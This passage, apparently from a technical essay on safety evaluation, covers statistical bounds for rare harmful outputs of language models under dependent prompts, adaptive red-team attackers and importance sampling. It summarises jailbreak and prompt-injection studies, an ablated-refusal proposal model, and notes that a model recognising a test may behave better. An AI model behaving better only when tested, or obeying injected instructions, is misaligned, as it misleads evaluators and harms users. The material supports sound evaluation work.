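The approximation works again if the developer counts clusters of failures rather than individual failures. Arratia and colleagues treat the number of clusters as Poisson and model their sizes separately. *Stein's method and locally dependent point process approximation* (2011) describes this approach as natural for clustered rare events. In the example, the sample contains one vulnerable prompt on average, so the approximate chance of a clean test is e⁻¹, or 36.8%, which is very close to the true chance.

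Moderate deviations results for the Poisson distribution have a similar requirement. Chen and colleagues require that, given w failures in total, the expected number of joint failures among neighbours is at most a small multiple of w². Ten failures from one prompt make 90 ordered pairs, so the multiple would have to be about 0.9. Liu and Xia shift the Poisson distribution so that it can match the variance of a dependent count. They did not design this method for the left tail, and using it there in the example would put the chance of a clean test at about 18%, half its true value.

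Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Cramér-type Moderate deviations under local dependence*, bound the relative error of the normal approximation at z standard deviations by a multiple of κ²(1 + z³), where κ is the largest neighbourhood size. In the best case, the bound also shrinks like 1/√n. If prompts come in separate families, κ is the family size, so families of 100 make the bound 10,000 times as large as it would be for independent trials, other things being equal.

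Other theorems require trials to become less dependent the farther apart they are in the sequence. *Bernstein inequality and moderate deviations under strong mixing conditions* (2012) proves a moderate deviation principle for bounded variables whose dependence decays exponentially with distance. *A Bernstein type inequality and moderate deviations for weakly dependent sequences* (Merlevède, Peligrad and Rio, 2009) allows some slower rates of decay. Responses to the same prompt do not meet this requirement, because the first response is as strongly correlated with the hundredth as with the second.

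Whether template families meet these conditions depends on how the developer enlarges the test. If the developer keeps adding independently chosen templates and each family stays the same size, the dependence is confined to each family and the theorems apply in the limit. If the developer only adds variants of the same templates, the dependence persists, and the observed rate approaches the average for those templates instead of p. Separate templates can also share a jailbreak trick, which would make b₃ positive and the groups of dependent results larger than single template families.

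A developer who writes 1,000 prompts from ten independently chosen templates and sees no failures has ten independent trials. The guaranteed 95% upper bound on the harm rate for new templates is 26%.

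## Adaptive attackers

Real attackers read the model's replies. If a model refuses a request because it mentions a weapon, the attacker can reword the request and try again. An *adaptive attacker* chooses each attempt based on earlier replies, so the prompts are not fixed before the test begins, and the chance of a failure can change with every attempt.

Let Xₜ be 1 if attempt t is a failure and 0 otherwise. The *conditional failure rate*, pₜ, is the probability that attempt t is a failure, given everything that came before it. For independent trials from one source, pₜ always equals p. For an adaptive attacker, pₜ might be 1 in 10,000 at first and 1 in 2 after the attacker finds a weakness. It can also differ between two runs by the same attacker, because a chance difference in an early reply may lead to different later attempts.

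Adaptive attacks can make the developer's bound unreliable in three ways. The attempts depend on each other, testers tend to stop when they find a harmful output, and the attacker learns, so the failure rate during the test may differ from the rate afterwards. The dependence has little effect on the bound, and some formulas account for stopping, but no formula can correct for the attacker's learning.

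### Dependence between attempts

Consider the running product

Mₙ = (1 − X₁)/(1 − p₁) · (1 − X₂)/(1 − p₂) · … · (1 − Xₙ)/(1 − pₙ)

Given the history, 1 − Xₜ has an average of 1 − pₜ, so each new factor has an average of 1, whatever the attacker does. The product of these factors is therefore a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. It starts at 1, so its average is 1 after any number of attempts. Since it is never negative, the probability that it reaches 1/α is at most α.

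After a clean test, every Xₜ is zero and Mₙ is 1 divided by the product of the terms 1 − pₜ. Each of these terms is at most e^(−pₜ), so Mₙ is at least e^(p₁ + … + pₙ). If the sum of the conditional rates were above ln(1/α), Mₙ would be above 1/α. Therefore

P(no failures, and p₁ + … + pₙ > ln(1/α)) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the developer can claim after a clean test that the conditional rates add up to at most 3.0. The rule of three therefore still holds for the average rate along the path the attacker actually took. After 10,000 clean attempts, that average is at most 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The bound holds without any assumption about the attacker's strategy, memory or skill.

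The same reasoning applies to repeated prompts. If the history includes the choice of prompt, pₜ is the rate of harmful outputs for the prompt sent at step t, and the bound applies to the average of these rates over the prompts tried.

A single failure makes Mₙ zero for good, so a test with failures needs a different quantity. For any fixed c above zero, the average of e^(−cXₜ) given the history is 1 − pₜ(1 − e^(−c)), which is at most e^(−pₜ(1 − e^(−c))). It follows that

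exp((1 − e^(−c)) · (p₁ + … + pₙ) − cS)

never rises on average, and it also reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Solving for the sum gives a bound for S failures:

p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ (cS + ln(1/α)) / (1 − e^(−c))

For two failures, α = 0.05 and c = 1, the bound is 5.0/0.632, or 7.9. The exact bound for independent trials is 6.3.

The developer has to set c before the test, because choosing the best value afterwards would mean reporting the lowest of many bounds. A large c suits a test that is likely to find no failures. With c = 3, the bound is 3.2 after no failures and 9.5 after two, while with c = 1 it is 4.7 after none and 7.9 after two.

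Statisticians often describe a quantity like Mₙ as the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets all of it, at fair odds, that the next output will be harmless. A single harmful output leaves this gambler with nothing. With c = 1, the gambler bets only part of the fortune each time and keeps about 37% of it after each harmful output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about the inner workings of neural networks, uses bets of this kind to get intervals that adapt to the variance of the data.

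In the larger test, with 25 failures in 250,000 trials and α = 5 × 10⁻⁵, the formula with c = 1 gives an average rate of at most 2.21 in 10,000. The exact bound was 2.03 in 10,000 and the quadratic moderate deviations bound was 2.37, but both assumed independent trials.

### Moderate deviations for martingales

Moderate deviations theory might offer a tighter bound, because a version of Cramér's theorem exists for martingales. Fan, Grama and Liu (2012), in *Cramér large deviation expansions for martingales under Bernstein's condition*, compare the tail of a martingale with the normal tail. Here the martingale is S − (p₁ + … + pₙ), the failure count minus the sum of the conditional rates.

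Their theorem has two conditions. No single attempt may contribute too much to the total spread, which is easy to satisfy when many failures are expected. The other condition concerns the total conditional variance, p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ). However the test goes, this total must stay within a fraction δ² of some constant V chosen in advance, and δ may not exceed one half. At x standard deviations from the centre, for x up to some multiple of √V, the theorem then gives

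|ln(true tail / normal tail)| ≤ C · (x³ε + x²δ² + (1 + x)(ε|ln ε| + δ))

where ε is of order 1/√V and C is an unspecified constant. For independent trials with a common rate, δ is zero and the error has the same form as in the lemma that Doukhan and colleagues quote.

An attacker who learns breaks the variance condition. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts, initially with a conditional success rate of 1 in 10,000. In half of campaigns, the attacker discovers a weakness after 5,000 attempts and succeeds half the time from then on. The total conditional variance is about 1 without the discovery and about 1,250 with it, so no constant V is within 25% of both. The failure count is usually either 0 to 3 or close to 2,500, so no single normal curve describes its distribution.

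Slower learning is also a problem. If the attacker's rate ends up at 1% in some campaigns and 2% in others, the variance can differ between campaigns by almost a factor of two. At the strict error level of 5 × 10⁻⁵, x is 3.89 and x² is about 15, so even a 5% uncertainty in the variance adds 0.76 times the unknown constant to the error. A developer could restore the condition by stopping each campaign when its total variance reached V, but this would require knowing every pₜ.

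The bound (cS + ln(1/α))/(1 − e^(−c)) requires neither condition and holds for any number of attempts. I see no reason to prefer a moderate deviations interval to this bound for adaptive attackers.

### Stopping when something is found

Testers rarely fix the number of attempts and stick to it. Suppose, for simplicity, that trials are independent and a developer wants to show that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough. If one failure turns up, the developer extends the test to 4,744 trials, which is enough for a test with one failure. If there are two failures by then, the developer goes on to 6,296.

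Each of these sample sizes is correct if the developer commits to it in advance. But a developer who can extend the test gets three chances to pass, so a model with a harm rate just above 1 in 1,000 passes 9.4% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer could extend the test without limit, the model would be certain to pass eventually.

A *confidence sequence* solves this. It is a series of bounds, one for each number of trials, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − α, so the developer may look at the results after every trial and stop for any reason. The martingale bounds already have this property because, by Ville's inequality, the probability that such a gambler's fortune *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the game lasts.

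| Failures so far | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, size fixed in advance | Trials with a confidence sequence, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,996 | 4,739 |
| 1 | 4,744 | 6,321 |
| 2 | 6,296 | 7,903 |

For these counts, being free to stop at any time raises the required sample size about as much as one extra failure would. If the developer intends to give up at the first failure, a very large c brings the 4,739 back down to 2,996.

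An adaptive attacker can create the same problem in a test of fixed length. An attacker who switches to harmless questions whenever the failure count happens to be low effectively stops the test at that moment. The exact bound of 6.3 for two failures therefore isn't guaranteed to hold for the average rate along an attacker's path.

Some confidence sequences are too loose for rare harms. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one whose margin is √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the error level. With δ = 0.05, the margin after 10,000 clean trials is 1.8%, almost 60 times the bound from the rule of three. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* explains that margins of this type depend only on the number of trials and the range of the outcomes, not on how much the outcomes vary.

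Much of the work on adaptive sampling also concerns an adaptive tester. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the tester chooses which questions to ask to estimate a model's average score on a fixed benchmark with fewer queries. That average doesn't depend on which questions the tester picks. An attacker who invents new prompts isn't drawing them from a fixed benchmark, so a record with no harmful outputs can bound only the average probability of harm over the sequence of prompts the attacker actually tried.

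Other tests continue until they produce a set number of failures, n₀, so the number of trials, N, is random. Bai and Lam give the exact interval for this design, assuming that trials are independent and share one harm rate. The upper bound is the harm rate at which the probability of needing N or more trials is α. Needing N or more trials means seeing at most n₀ − 1 failures in the first N − 1 trials, so the developer can use the ordinary exact upper bound for n₀ − 1 failures in N − 1 trials.

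If the developer tests until the first failure and it comes on trial 10,000, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0 in 10,000. If the developer had planned 10,000 trials and seen one failure, the bound would be 4.7 in 10,000. The bounds differ, even though both tests had one failure in 10,000 trials, because the stopping rule guaranteed that the first test would end in a failure.

When testers stop at the first failure, the observed rate overstates the true rate on average. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the observed rate (1/N for a test that stops after N responses) averages 9.2 in 10,000 over many tests, because a few early failures produce very high rates. Many automated attacks stop at the first success, so their successes per response have the same bias. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a judge used to decide when to stop also affects which responses the test contains.

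Choosing which finished runs to report is a more serious mistake. Suppose a developer makes ten runs of 1,000 independent trials against a model with a harm rate of 0.3%. Each run has a 5% chance of producing no harmful outputs, so the chance that at least one run produces none is 40%. A developer who reports only the run with the fewest harmful outputs will therefore publish a nominal 95% bound of 0.3% or less for 40% of such models. Pooling all ten runs avoids this error.

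### What the attacker has learned

The bound for a clean test applies only to the attempts already made. Suppose a model's conditional failure rate is 10⁻⁴ during a red team's first 5,000 attempts, while the team studies the refusals. The team then works out what triggers them, and half of its later attempts succeed.

If the team's budget ends after attempt 5,000, the test has a 61% chance of producing no successes. In that case, the developer reports that the average rate along the path was at most 6 in 10,000, which is correct because the true average was 1 in 10,000. But an attacker who makes ten more attempts has a 99.9% chance of at least one success.

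No formula applied to the first 5,000 replies could have revealed the weakness, because those replies have the same distribution whether attempt 5,001 has a failure rate of one half or zero. Ten more attempts would almost certainly have exposed it, but a developer who has seen only refusals can't know that.

The bound doesn't transfer to other attackers either. Another team might discover a successful attack at attempt 50, or start with it because somebody had published it. The prompts in an adaptive test come from one attacker's reactions to one series of replies, so there is no stated source from which to draw new ones. To generalise, the developer has to repeat the whole process.

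### The campaign as the trial

Kaur concludes that the trial in adaptive red-teaming is the *campaign*, one complete attack from a fresh start to the end of its budget. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. An independent repetition requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting probes as independent trials.

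Suppose 30 independent campaigns of 100 probes each produce no harmful outputs. The campaign rate is the probability that a new campaign of this kind succeeds, and its exact 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. Counting the 3,000 probes as trials would give 0.1%.

Both numbers can be correct, because they bound different rates. The 0.1% applies to the average probe along the 30 paths. At that rate, a campaign of 100 probes would succeed about 9.5% of the time, so the two bounds agree. Quoting 0.1% as an attacker's chance of success, or using it for longer campaigns, is wrong. If probes were independent, the bound for a campaign of 1,000 probes would be 63%. If the attacker learns, 30 campaigns of 100 probes give no bound below 100% for a campaign of 1,000.

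The number of failures in a campaign is a poor measure of how many weaknesses a model has. *CART* (2026), which included 49 adaptive runs against one model, notes that an early success can lead the search towards similar strategies. Ten failures in one campaign may therefore all come from the same weakness. Whether a campaign produced any failure, and after how many attempts, is more informative.

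A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if the attackers are good. Kaur writes q₁ for the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ for the same probability against an acceptable one. A clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

In Kaur's example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so one clean campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts that caused failures in 1 of 1,000 trials with an unsafe model and 1 of 2,000 with an acceptable one would need about 4,400 clean trials to lower the odds as much. If q₀ were 0.85 instead, the attackers would usually succeed against acceptable models too, so five clean campaigns would lower the odds by a factor of only 7.6.

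These figures are illustrative, and both rates are hard to measure. To measure q₁, Kaur asks developers to run the same campaigns against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Without that rate, a clean campaign could mean that the model is safe or that the attackers were weak. A model that recognises the test and behaves better would also make q₁ look higher than it is.

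### Adapting compared with repeating

Adaptive attacks usually get more attempts than fixed prompts, so a large gap in success rate between the two does not prove that attackers learn from the replies. The fair comparison is with an attacker who makes the same number of attempts but ignores the replies.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared adaptive attacks with independent repeated attempts while testing monitors for Google's Gemini models. They gave an attacker model up to ten turns on each of 100 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with 20 runs per request. After each turn, the attacker was told whether it had got past the monitor and whether it had drawn a harmful response. For each request, they also computed how often ten independent repetitions of the first turn would have succeeded. Repetition succeeded more often than adaptation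 at every number of turns above one.

The result held after an automated search improved the attacker's instructions and raised its first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. Adaptation did better than repetition only when the attacker also saw successes and failures from other runs, and then by a negligible margin. The study's estimate of the success rate from repetition is, if anything, too low. It substitutes each request's observed first-turn success rate for θ in 1 − (1 − θ)ᵀ, where T is the number of turns, and random error in the observed rate lowers the formula's average. But the study covers only one kind of attacker with at most ten turns, and a more skilful attacker might learn more.

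Other comparisons don't settle whether adaptation helps. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and 35% of the time in one. The paper attributes the improvement to adaptation, but five independent tries at 35% each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. If some requests are much harder than others, independent tries would do worse than that, so adaptation may have helped. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a multi-turn attack's higher success rate may come from a larger search budget. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of responses and parallel searches allowed, one attack went from leading another by 32 percentage points to trailing it by 50.

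*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps. Franco sent 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic models and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
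| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The trial unit differs between rows. An attempt with a fixed template is one prompt, while an adaptive attempt is a whole search. Another adaptive attack in the study succeeded in 7.7% of attempts against Opus 4.8, and each attempt could use 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams, or 96 responses. If template attempts were independent and each had a 0.17% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 96 attempts would be 15%.

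The number of tries probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Most adaptive successes came within one or two rounds. Two rounds in eight streams are 16 responses, and 16 independent template attempts would succeed only 2.7% of the time. The persuasion results suggest another part of the explanation. Against Fable 5.1, an attack without any feedback came within about a point of the full search, so much of the advantage there may come from writing a good prompt for each request. Against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the search did far better than persuasion. (The attacker model also changed between the tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.)

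There is stronger evidence that attackers gain from adapting to a particular defence over a long search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had found rates near zero for the majority. Against two of the defences, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and an adaptive search more than 95%. They deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets, so the study can't separate the effect of learning from that of persistence, though a developer who wants to know whether a determined attacker will succeed may not need that distinction.

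He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, find a smaller gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For one model, the highest success rate against each defence, averaged across defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But they measured the first figure on 420 cases and, to save computation, the second on only 40 cases selected as vulnerable. Taking the highest of several rates also inflates the result more in a small sample. If six independent attacks each had a true success rate of 10%, the highest of their observed rates on 40 cases would average about 16%. The paper's own defence, trained against varied attacks, kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%.

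*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes another defence that held up well. The defence stopped 94% of a fixed set of injected instructions, and an attacker that coordinated several channels succeeded in none of 30 scenarios. The 95% upper bound on that attacker's success rate is again 9.5%. An attacker with the fixed set's 6% success rate would have had a 16% chance of failing in all 30 scenarios, so the result does not show that the coordinated attacks were weaker than the fixed set.

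Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate an attacker's success. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, for prompt injection in a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, eight would be enough to reach 79%. The success rate presumably rose more slowly because some scenarios were easy to attack and others nearly impossible. Safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed.

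If attackers learn from earlier attempts, the true figure can be higher than the one calculated by assuming independent attempts, so the developer has to run red-team campaigns as long as the attacks it is worried about.

### Running and reporting the campaigns

Before testing, the developer fixes the number of campaigns, the attempts allowed in each, the judge, the error level and the stopping rule. Operators don't exchange notes until all campaigns are over, automated attackers get new random seeds for each campaign, and the target model starts each one with no memory of earlier attacks.

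It is easy to overlook state that the target carries from one attack to the next. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an assistant by email. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. At first the assistant processed emails in batches. Obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval switched to a fresh context for each email. After about 500 emails, the assistant had also written in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise.

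If the emails were independent trials, the record would put the success rate below 0.05% per email. Even without independence, 0.05% is a valid bound on the average success rate over the sequence of emails, but many of those emails went to an assistant that was already on guard. The attackers could also hardly adapt, because the assistant had instructions not to reply. The challenge is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who gets an answer to every attempt.

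Operators may not be independent even if they never speak to each other, because they have read the same published attacks. If five people run six campaigns each, it is safer to count people than campaigns. If no campaign produces a harmful output, counting five people gives an upper bound of 45%, while counting 30 campaigns gives 9.5%. As with repeated prompts, running more campaigns with the same people is not a substitute for recruiting new ones.

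The results should show how the attack success rate changes with the number of attempts. For example, a developer could run 60 independent campaigns of up to 1,000 attempts each and record the attempt at which each campaign first produces a harmful output.

| Attempts allowed | Campaigns with a failure, of 60 | Observed rate | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
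| 100 | 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 15.0% | 24.7% |

The developer should also publish how often equally long runs of independent first attempts succeed. In this example, a 5% rate for 100 attempts would become 40% for 1,000 if every attempt had the same rate, but only 15% of campaigns succeeded, probably because some were much harder than others. It would be more alarming if the campaigns that had not yet succeeded became more likely to succeed with each further attempt. Differences between campaigns cannot cause that pattern, because the easy ones succeed first, leaving the harder ones. Either the attackers are learning or the model's resistance is wearing down.

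A single success rate doesn't show how successes are distributed across environments. Anthropic gives its adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reports the share of all attacks that succeed, which was 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards. In a test with 30 environments and 3,000 attempts, that rate would mean 42 successes, which could all come from one environment or be spread over all 30.

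A count of scenarios is easier to interpret. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5, a later model, in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3% per scenario. This bound applies to attackers who are as capable as the testers and have no more attempts than the testers had.

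## Rates too low for direct sampling

Showing with 95% confidence that a harm rate is below 10⁻⁷ takes about 30 million trials with no harmful outputs. At five million queries a day, that is six days of the developer's traffic. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag about 30,000 harmless outputs in those trials for people to review. Even a harm rate of 10⁻⁷ would produce a harmful output every two days on average at that traffic.

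To use fewer trials, developers can sample from a model that fails more often and correct for the difference. They can also extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to failing, or search for harmful outputs and add up their probabilities. None of these methods gives the guaranteed upper bound that the exact interval provides.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the prompt-level rate θ of a *target* model from the responses of a second model, the *proposal*, which fails more often. Let π(x) be the probability that the target gives response x to the prompt, and g(x) the probability that the proposal does. Language models generate text in tokens (words or parts of words) and assign each one a probability, so anyone with full access to both models can compute π(x) and g(x) by multiplication. The ratio w(x) = π(x)/g(x) is the response's *weight*. After k responses from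 the proposal, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/k) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ), summed over i from 1 to k

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The proposal gives response x with probability g(x), and g(x) · w(x) = π(x), so the estimate equals θ on average. This requires a proposal that can produce every harmful response the target can.

Suppose the target has only two harmful responses to a prompt.

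| Harmful response | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 20% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| B | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The true θ is 10⁻⁷. If 1,000 responses from the proposal include 190 of A and 106 of B, the estimate is (190 × 3 + 106 × 4) × 10⁻⁷/1,000, or 0.994 × 10⁻⁷. Its standard error is about 5% of θ. Direct sampling would need about four billion responses to be as precise.

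Angell and colleagues applied the method to five small open-weight models, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any jailbreak. As a reference, they sampled 10,000 responses to each request directly from each model. Many requests that looked safe after one response eventually produced a failure.

| Model | Requests with a failure, single most likely response | Requests with a failure, 10,000 sampled responses |
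|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's false positives, which add up over repeated responses, may account for part of the last column.

To build a proposal, Angell and colleagues compare a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference is a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it from the activations makes the model refuse less. They then bring this unsafe version closer to the target by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token and, optionally, switching back to the target after the first few tokens. They set the strength of each adjustment with an automated search on a tenth of the requests.

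With 1,000 responses per request, the weighted estimates generally agreed with the reference. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and its advantage was greater for rarer behaviour. It could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

The reference sample is too small to check much lower rates. Ten failures in 10,000 responses give an exact 95% interval of 4.8 to 18.4 in 10,000, which applies to the direct estimate, not the weighted one. The comparison also excludes requests with no failures in the reference sample. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would usually be excluded. If it did produce a failure, its reference rate would be at least 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too low to check by direct sampling.

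Even a correct estimate applies only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original wording and 0.19 for one paraphrase.

### Why the weights rule out an exact interval

The exact interval works because the harm rate alone determines the distribution of the failure count. The distribution of a weighted mean also depends on the weight and frequency of every harmful response the proposal could produce, including those that never appeared. Without that information, we cannot compute the tail probability that we would need to invert to get an exact interval.

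If the example has a third harmful response, C, which the target produces with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷ and the proposal with probability 10⁻⁵, then C's weight is 0.09 and the true θ rises to 10⁻⁶. About 99% of samples of 1,000 responses contain no C, and their estimates stay around 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true rate. In the other 1%, one C makes the estimate about 90 times too high. These errors cancel on average over repeated tests, but a developer runs the test only once.

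The sample variance does not show whether C is missing. If it is, the one-sided 95% normal bound is 1.07 × 10⁻⁷, and the true rate is about 180 estimated standard errors above the estimate. In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) describe how, in general, a badly chosen proposal can produce many rare events with moderate weights and a stable sample variance while missing the most probable events under the target.

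Knowing the maximum weight makes a guarantee possible, but the resulting bound is loose. Suppose the developer tosses a fair coin before each response to decide whether the target or the unsafe model writes it. The combined proposal then produces every response at least half as often as the target does, so no weight exceeds 2. The Chernoff bound for weighted outcomes applies, but even with no failures it gives an upper limit of 2 × 3.0/k, twice that of the rule of three. To get a tighter limit than direct sampling gives, the developer would have to know that every harmful response, including those nobody has seen, has a weight far below 1.

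A guaranteed lower bound is easier to get. The weighted estimate is never negative and has mean θ, so it is 20θ or more in at most 5% of samples. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound at any sample size, provided the developer fixed the proposal before drawing the sample. In the example without C, this bound is 5 × 10⁻⁹.

### Moderate deviations for weighted means

No exact distribution is available, so moderate deviations theory is a natural candidate. In *Moderate deviations for importance sampling estimators of risk measures*, Nyquist (2013) proves a moderate deviation principle for importance sampling and applies it to financial risk. The weights must be bounded, or their extreme values must be sufficiently rare. For a single harm rate, the rate function is again a parabola, u²/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of one weighted outcome under the proposal distribution.

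Unlike a simple failure rate, a weighted mean does not determine its own variance, so the developer has to estimate σ² from the sample. Dividing the estimate's distance from θ by the estimated standard error gives a *studentised* mean, also known as Student's t-statistic. *Self-normalized Cramér type moderate deviations for martingales and applications* (2023) gives an identity that converts its tail probabilities into those of a self-normalised sum, a sum divided by the square root of the sum of its squared terms:

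P(t-statistic ≥ x) = P(self-normalised sum ≥ x · √(k/(k + x² − 1)))

For k = 1,000 and x = 3.89, the square root is 0.993, so the two tails are almost the same.

Self-normalised sums are less sensitive to large weights than ordinary sums. *Cramér type moderate deviation theorems for self-normalized processes* (2014) notes that large deviations results for ordinary standardised sums require a finite moment generating function, which means extreme values must be exponentially rare, while a Cramér-type result for self-normalised sums requires only a finite third moment. Dividing by the sample's own spread helps because a huge term raises both the numerator and the denominator.

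The example with C meets this condition, since its largest weight is 0.09, but the theorem still does not help at k = 1,000. The relative error of the normal tail depends on the third absolute moment of one term divided by σ³√k. When C dominates both this moment and σ², the ratio is about 1/√(expected number of Cs in the sample). The sample has 0.01 expected Cs, so the ratio is 10, far too large for the approximation to be useful. The error therefore depends on an expected count here too, now of the responses with the largest weights. Reducing the ratio to 0.1 would take 100 expected Cs, which requires ten million responses from the proposal.

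Replacing the normal quantile with the quadratic moderate deviations quantile, 2.45, raises the upper bound only from 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.11 × 10⁻⁷, and the true rate is still nine times higher than that.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that an accurate relative estimate of a rare event takes about e^D samples when the logarithms of the weights do not vary too much. Here D, another relative entropy, is the average of ln(π(x)/(θ · g(x))) over the target's harmful responses. The formula gives about 3 responses for the example without C and 26,000 with it, although it is only a rough guide when one response dominates. A developer who has never seen C can't compute the 26,000 figure.

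Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that a small estimated variance is not evidence of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance in every problem, however bad the proposal distribution. The sample sizes in the proof are impractically large, but simulations show the same failure at ordinary sizes.

As an alternative, they suggest checking the largest weight's average share of the sum of all weights, including those of harmless responses. If this share is above about 1%, the sample is too small. A lower share suggests that the sample is large enough, but they give an example in which it isn't. Suppose the proposal chooses uniformly among a million outputs, while the target gives just over half its probability to one of them. That output is missing from 99.9% of samples of 1,000. In those samples, every weight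 is 0.5, so the largest share is 0.1%.

In that example the average weight is also 0.5, when it should be close to 1, so a developer who can compute the weights would notice that something is missing. This check does not work for rare harms. Response C accounts for less than a millionth of the target's probability, so its absence would not noticeably change the average weight.

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a proposal covering only the most probable failures can give accurate estimates with a moderate sample, even if the missed failures would make the variance enormous. If the target produced C with probability 10⁻⁹, leaving it out would lower the estimate by only 1%. The argument requires the proposal to cover the failures that contribute most to θ. A rate function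 identifies those failures in the problems the paper analyses, but no such function is available for a language model's harmful responses. Bai and colleagues also warn of underestimation.

The developer can reduce this risk by building proposals in several ways and comparing their estimates. A large disagreement shows that at least one proposal is missing something. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the proposals may all miss the same kind of failure.

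### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues estimate θ for each prompt in a small test and forecast the highest θ among many more prompts. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 responses usually looks harmless after one response, but its θ still shows how close the model comes to failing. The forecast has four steps:

1. For each of m test prompts, estimate θ and compute the score −ln(−ln θ), which rises with θ.
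2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share as a function of the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back into a rate. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the suitably scaled maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line far enough into the tail.

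Suppose the line passes through θ = 10⁻⁶ for the top 1 in 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for the top 1 in 1,000. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and along the line it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 10^(−2.67), or 0.22%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For two Claude models and the corresponding base models, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly defined θ as the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is lower than the probability of giving the same information in any wording.

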